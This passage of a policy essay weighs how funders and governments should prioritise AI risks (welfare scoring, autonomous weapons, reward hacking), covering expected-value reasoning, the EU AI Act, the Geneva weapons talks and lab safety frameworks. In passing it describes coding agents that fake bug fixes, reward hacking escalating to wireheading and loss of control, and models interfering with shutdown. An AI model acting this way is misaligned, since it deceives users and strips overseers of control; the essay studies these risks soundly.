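The foundation could pay for better information before choosing. Suppose it thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.1%. At the average of 0.3%, the reward hacking grant would prevent 150 units, so the foundation should choose scoring, which would prevent 200. If a study could reveal the true figure first, the foundation would choose reward hacking at 0.5%, preventing 250 units, and scoring at 0.1%, preventing 200, for an average of 225. The study would therefore be worth buying if it cost less than about 11% of the grant. If the foundation planned ten similar grants, it could justify spending slightly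 more than the value of one grant on the study.

Real studies leave some doubt, so they are worth less than this. A study is also useful here only if it could change the foundation's decision. If a study raised the expected harm from weapons from 100,000 units to 120,000, the foundation still wouldn't choose to work on weapons.

A large funder can also spread its money. Many funders rank projects and pay for them from the top down until the money runs out. Cox (2009) explains in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that this prevents less harm than it could when the projects' benefits are correlated. For example, the two highest-ranked grants might pay separate teams to test the same fraud model. If the first team finds most of the errors, the second adds little, and the money would have been better spent on a lower-ranked project on weapons. Projects can also fail together, for instance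 if they all depend on an AI company giving outsiders access to its models.

80,000 Hours suggests that a large group should spread its effort across several problems, but that an individual can focus on only one or two.

The value of work that reduces several risks depends less on any one estimate. Suppose a grant for independent testing would remove 1% of the harm from scoring, 0.05% of the harm from weapons and 0.02% of the harm from reward hacking. If the chance of losing control is 0.5%, the testing grant would prevent 100 + 50 + 100 = 250 units of harm, the same as the reward hacking grant. If the chance is 0.1%, it would still prevent 170 units, compared with 50 for the reward hacking grant. A foundation that can't decide which probability is right has a good reason to choose testing.

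It also matters whether the work can wait. If a foundation delays an audit of a welfare system by a year, more families will suffer in the meantime, but the audit will still be possible. If it delays work on limiting autonomous weapons until armies depend on them, or work on a flawed reward until an agent has taken control of it, the opportunity may be gone. When two options look about equally good, this is a reason to work first on the harm that nobody could undo. But early research may focus on systems that turn out to be unlike the dangerous ones, and a hasty law may be hard to repeal.

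Different organisations should also do different work, even if they agree on the ranking. Only an AI laboratory can change how it rewards its own models, and only governments can sign a treaty on weapons. An auditor with legal powers can demand a benefits agency's files, but a foundation can't. Skill matters in the same way for individuals. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A good welfare lawyer could therefore do more good working on benefits scoring than on reward hacking, even if reward hacking ranked first.

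### Small chances of enormous harm

Many people distrust calculations in which a small probability of an enormous harm outweighs everything else. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between two charities. For $2,000, the first will certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The second does speculative research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Most people's intuition is to save the person, but anyone who maximises expected value has to choose the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Philosophers call the view that the research is the better choice "fanaticism".

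Two common ways to avoid fanaticism are to ignore probabilities below some threshold and to limit how much any outcome can be worth. Both have strange consequences. Suppose a funder ignores any chance smaller than one in a million. The funder would see no value in any of ten projects that each reduce the risk of extinction by one in two million, but would consider a single project with the same total effect worth funding.

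If there is a limit on total value, the value of saving more lives depends on how much good the world already contains. A charity might then need to know how many people lived happy lives in ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that no theory avoids the problem completely. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. There are three ways out, and all of them are unattractive:

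- Accept all the trades, which gives up a certain good for almost no chance of anything.
- Refuse a trade at some point, even though it offers a vastly larger reward for a tiny extra risk.
- Hold that each ticket beats the previous one but that the last doesn't beat the first.

Wilkinson also doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

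Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that most practical choices involve small changes to moderate probabilities. A voter, for example, slightly raises the chances of a candidate who might win anyway. Work on extinction risks is similar, because neither survival nor extinction is certain without it. In the invented example, the grant would reduce the chance of losing control from 0.5% to 0.49975%, a difference of 1 in 400,000. People fasten their seat belts on short drives to guard against smaller risks than that. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a middle position, on which taking such gambles and refusing them are both rationally permissible.

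The philosophical objection is therefore strongest against arguments that rely on tiny changes in probability, such as one of Nick Bostrom's calculations, which uses a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. For AI, the lack of evidence is a bigger problem. A funder can give less weight to estimates that are little more than guesses without adopting a general rule against small probabilities.

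### Present harms or possible catastrophes

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. That is a fair question for society as a whole, but money a foundation spends on one kind of risk is not available for the other.

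The case for putting present harms first usually relies on these premises:

1. Present harms have real victims and known causes, while catastrophes are speculative.
2. People already know how to reduce many present harms, for example with audits and better appeals.
3. Money, expertise and political attention are limited.
4. Talk of extinction draws these resources away from present harms.

The case for putting catastrophes first relies on different ones:

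1. The probability of a catastrophe is too high to ignore, even if it is well below 50%.
2. A catastrophe would be so severe that its expected harm exceeds that of present harms, even without counting future generations.
3. Work done now can reduce the probability.
4. Nobody could repair the damage afterwards, so waiting for conclusive evidence could mean waiting too long.

Someone can accept most of both lists. For example, a funder who agrees that catastrophe is fairly likely but doubts that any current project would help should still spend the next grant on scoring. The most useful evidence for settling the dispute would therefore show whether current safety research works.

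Criticism of the most extreme forecasts has less effect on the choice of risks than it may seem. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically examines two works from the same year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By El Louadi's account, both claim that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Both rely on a sequence in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and then turns out to have lethal goals. Doubts about any step are a good reason to reject near certainty, but the case for prevention doesn't depend on near certainty. In the invented example, a chance of just over 0.4% is enough to put reward hacking first.

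The claim that talk of extinction diverts resources from present harms also needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of it. In one version of the claim, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may have caused the talk of extinction too. Even if the talk increased investment, that wouldn't necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation and promoting self-regulation. To support the claim, its proponents would still have to show that these executives owe their influence to talk of extinction.

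Some researchers reject the division between present harms and catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, people who lose trust in their government after a scoring scandal may be less willing to follow its instructions in a pandemic.

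If this is right, work on present harms is worth more than it appears. Suppose the scoring grant in the example also removed 0.01% of the expected harm from losing control. That would add 50 units, bringing its total to 250, the same as the reward hacking grant's. But the 2022 paper describes itself as only a first step and leaves numerical estimates to later research, so nobody knows whether the real effect is that large.

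### Experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

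The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of present harms.

| Experiment, 2024 | Participants | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
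| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the first increase, 0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 in May came very close to significance. It is the only result that supports the distraction claim, since people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. But the effect did not appear in the larger June experiment, where people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

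These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop worrying about present harms. They don't show what years of such coverage would do, because participants read only five headlines. The experiments also can't show how funders or governments respond. A foundation with a fixed budget has to spend less on one danger to spend more on the other, even if people there worry more about both.

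*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

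A study of institutions would need different data. Researchers could compare foundations' grants and regulators' workloads before and after talk of extinction became widespread in 2023. They would also have to estimate how much work on present harms would have grown without that talk. Spending on both extinction risks and present harms could have risen because ChatGPT made people more interested in AI, even if talk of extinction slowed the growth of work on present harms.

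## Checking current priorities against the evidence

Even a well-made ranking of risks has no effect if lawmakers, diplomats and laboratories put their work elsewhere. To check for this, an auditor records the estimated risk, the rules that apply and the current effort for each pathway to harm. Where these don't match, the auditor looks for the reason.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes material for a broad audit of this kind. It maps laws and policies onto its risk categories and separately reports which risks experts consider most severe. An auditor also has to read the rules, because a simple count of documents may treat a ban that nobody enforces the same as a law backed by a well-staffed inspectorate.

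### What the EU's ban on social scoring covers

The European Union's AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban covers AI systems that rate or classify people "over a certain period of time based on their social behaviour" or on their personal characteristics. The score must also lead to one of two results:

- bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
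- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did

The ban applies to companies as well as public bodies. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives examples of what is banned. A town may not cut off residents' benefits because a score counts late library books and too little volunteering against them. A welfare agency may not estimate fraud risk from the nationality of a claimant's spouse. Adding a human check doesn't make such a system legal if the score still plays a large enough part in the decision. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

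Ordinary welfare scoring remains legal under the EU AI Act. An agency may look for fraud using lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which used data such as assets and earlier claims, would probably pass this test. The Dutch childcare model probably would not, since it closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of a banned system. The Act might not apply to a European copy of Robodebt at all, because it doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

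The ban therefore deals mainly with irrelevant data and excessive penalties. Most of the Act's protection against plain errors is in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that decide who gets public benefits. These rules require risk management, good data, human oversight and monitoring, but they don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for benefits systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

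The delay happened partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Companies and agencies can reasonably object to meeting requirements that nobody has spelled out. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only bought time. Most welfare campaigners criticise the delay from the opposite side.

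Enforcement of the ban is hard to judge. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under it. Agencies may have dropped the worst systems, or nobody may be looking for violations. Data protection law still applies, and the Dutch regulator used it to fine the finance ministry.

The ban does little about scoring for control, because the governments most likely to use such scoring are outside the EU. Amnesty International has criticised the Act for letting European firms export systems they couldn't sell at home.

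### Why the Geneva talks produced no treaty

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a police force use the same recognition software, the Act covers only the police use. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is better suited to regulating lethal force.

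The main international forum on lethal autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and agreed on a description of these weapons and on the need for human judgement and control. The group's chair presented the result at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Austria complained there that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an unofficial machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

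The full conference met in Geneva in November. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. The positions below come from the September transcript, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which relays reports by Politico and NPR.

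| Countries | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |
| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| China | A next step that every country could accept |
| India | More time for discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
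| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | No binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| Russia | No negotiations and no new restrictions |

The convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one country can block them. This gives the most power to countries that want no new rules, because they get what they want if the talks fail. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of binding rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

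*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for such rules, but the account is detailed and fits the press reports. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and it later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

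Supporters could try a forum where no single country has a veto. Campaigners and friendly governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks, because splitting them among several forums could deepen divisions. Whether to move them depends on which harm the treaty is meant to prevent. A treaty without the major powers might still slow the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, since many smaller producers could join, but it would do almost nothing about escalation between two powers that had stayed out.

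### How rules and laboratories treat loss of control

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 suggests how to do this and names four such risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Reward hacking might lead to loss of control, but no law sets a limit on reward hacking itself.

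A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test its models against that standard and hold back any that fail. It also agrees to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The five days start when the company learns of the breach, so the rule would not have helped Hugging Face during the week or so before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done.

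Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, although the Act's own duties still apply to it. According to the European Parliament timeline, following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

Laboratories also have frameworks of their own, which they revise often, so a description needs a date:

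- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches the "high" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development too. "Undermining safeguards", the category closest to wireheading, was a research topic with no threshold.
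- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 does cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. The same revision dropped an earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

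These frameworks focus on catastrophes. None of the three limits how often a model may cheat at ordinary work, so a company could fully follow its framework and still sell a coding agent that fakes bug fixes. Customers have to rely on other protections, such as the EU's revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply from 9 December 2026.

### Where money and researchers go

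There is no standard statistic for spending on preventing harm from any of the three cases. A benefits agency pays for checks on its own fraud model out of its staff budget, and an army counts safety tests as part of the cost of the weapon. The available figures measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of how neglected each case is.

The Dutch government planned to increase its data protection authority's funding for coordinating the oversight of algorithms from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million in 2026. This covers every kind of algorithm, not only those used for scoring. The government's budget for putting the childcare scandal right is €11.3 billion, about 3,000 times the 2026 amount. Better oversight would be worth the money even if it had only a small chance of preventing another such scandal.

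Figures for weapons mostly cover what governments spend on building them. The US Defense Department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, though part of this was for remotely piloted drones. Figures for spending on efforts to limit such weapons are much harder to find. The expert group's 30 days of meetings measure diplomatic effort, but they leave out the work of campaigners and of military lawyers who review new weapons.

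Work on reward hacking is part of AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them in technical research. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, including the reward hacking of human oversight. Neither figure measures how much went to reward hacking alone, and laboratories don't publish what they spend on fixing it.

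### Good and bad reasons for a mismatch

The table sets the five-year estimates suggested earlier beside the main European rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Pathway and event | Estimated chance by end of 2031 | Main rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: 20,000 people wrongly penalised | 60% to 95% | High-risk rules | Start in December 2027 |
| Scoring: a second government detains 10,000 | 10% to 60% | Social scoring ban | Applies, but only inside the EU |
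| Weapons: one attack kills 50 civilians | 3% to 20% | General laws of war | No specific treaty; talks until 2028 |
| Reward hacking: faulty work injures somebody | 45% to 99% | Product rules | High-risk part starts in August 2028 |
| Reward hacking: wireheading disempowers humanity | 0.01% to 0.5% | Duties on systemic risk | Apply since August 2025 |

Specific rules already apply to loss of control of an advanced agent, the least likely event, while those for the two most likely events do not yet apply. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody could repair the damage after losing control of such an agent, whereas courts can order refunds for wrong debts. That is a reason to act early on loss of control, but not to act late on benefits systems, since different officials could have done that work at the same time.

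The AI Act leaves out military weapons because the EU has no legal power to regulate its members' armies through it, so it would make no sense to criticise the Commission for the gap. The 27 national governments kept that power, so they don't have the same excuse. An auditor should therefore check who can act on a risk, and whether they are acting, before concluding that nobody is responsible for it.

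Military interest is harder to assess, because a country under attack has a good reason to want weapons that save its soldiers. One test of an objection to limits is whether it would still apply if every rival accepted the same limits. The objection "we need these because the enemy will have them" would not, so it is an argument for a treaty, provided that each side could check the other's compliance. The argument that the weapons spare civilians would still apply, but it needs evidence from the field. In September Russia claimed large humanitarian advantages for autonomous weapons without presenting any such evidence.

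Some harms, such as cheating by coding agents, get attention because they are easy to count. People's fear of criticising a government is harder to count. Funders can reasonably prefer work whose results they can check, but it is a mistake to treat a harm as small because nobody has measured it, especially when the people who hold the evidence, such as armies, would rather not publish it.

The worst reason for neglecting a harm is that its victims have little influence. Families on benefits rarely have lobbyists, and civilians in Somalia can't vote in American elections. Lawmakers and the people who run laboratories would die in a human extinction like everyone else, but few of them will ever be falsely accused of fraud. Governments have special duties to their own citizens, which can justify spending more on them but not refusing to investigate how many foreigners an airstrike killed.

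### When to redo a priority list

A priority list needs review when an estimate crosses a threshold that would change the ranking. In the earlier example of a foundation with one grant, that threshold was a 0.4% chance of losing control of an agent. Writing these thresholds beside the ranking helps people check a new result against them in minutes. If nobody can say what evidence would change an item's rank, the order is probably based on habit.

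The first confirmed case of a new kind of harm is another sign, because it can greatly change an estimate that relied on theory and expert judgement. One more case of a harm that is already well documented changes the estimate very little, even if it is shocking and widely reported.

A funder who reviewed only the size of each risk would miss changes in rules and remedies, which can make a grant more or less useful even when the danger stays the same. After Geneva, a grant to lobby for a binding treaty within the convention is worth less than it was in October, because the countries that blocked one can still veto it. A grant to help benefits agencies test their models may be worth more, because the agencies have until December 2027 to prepare and only one of the technical standards to guide them.
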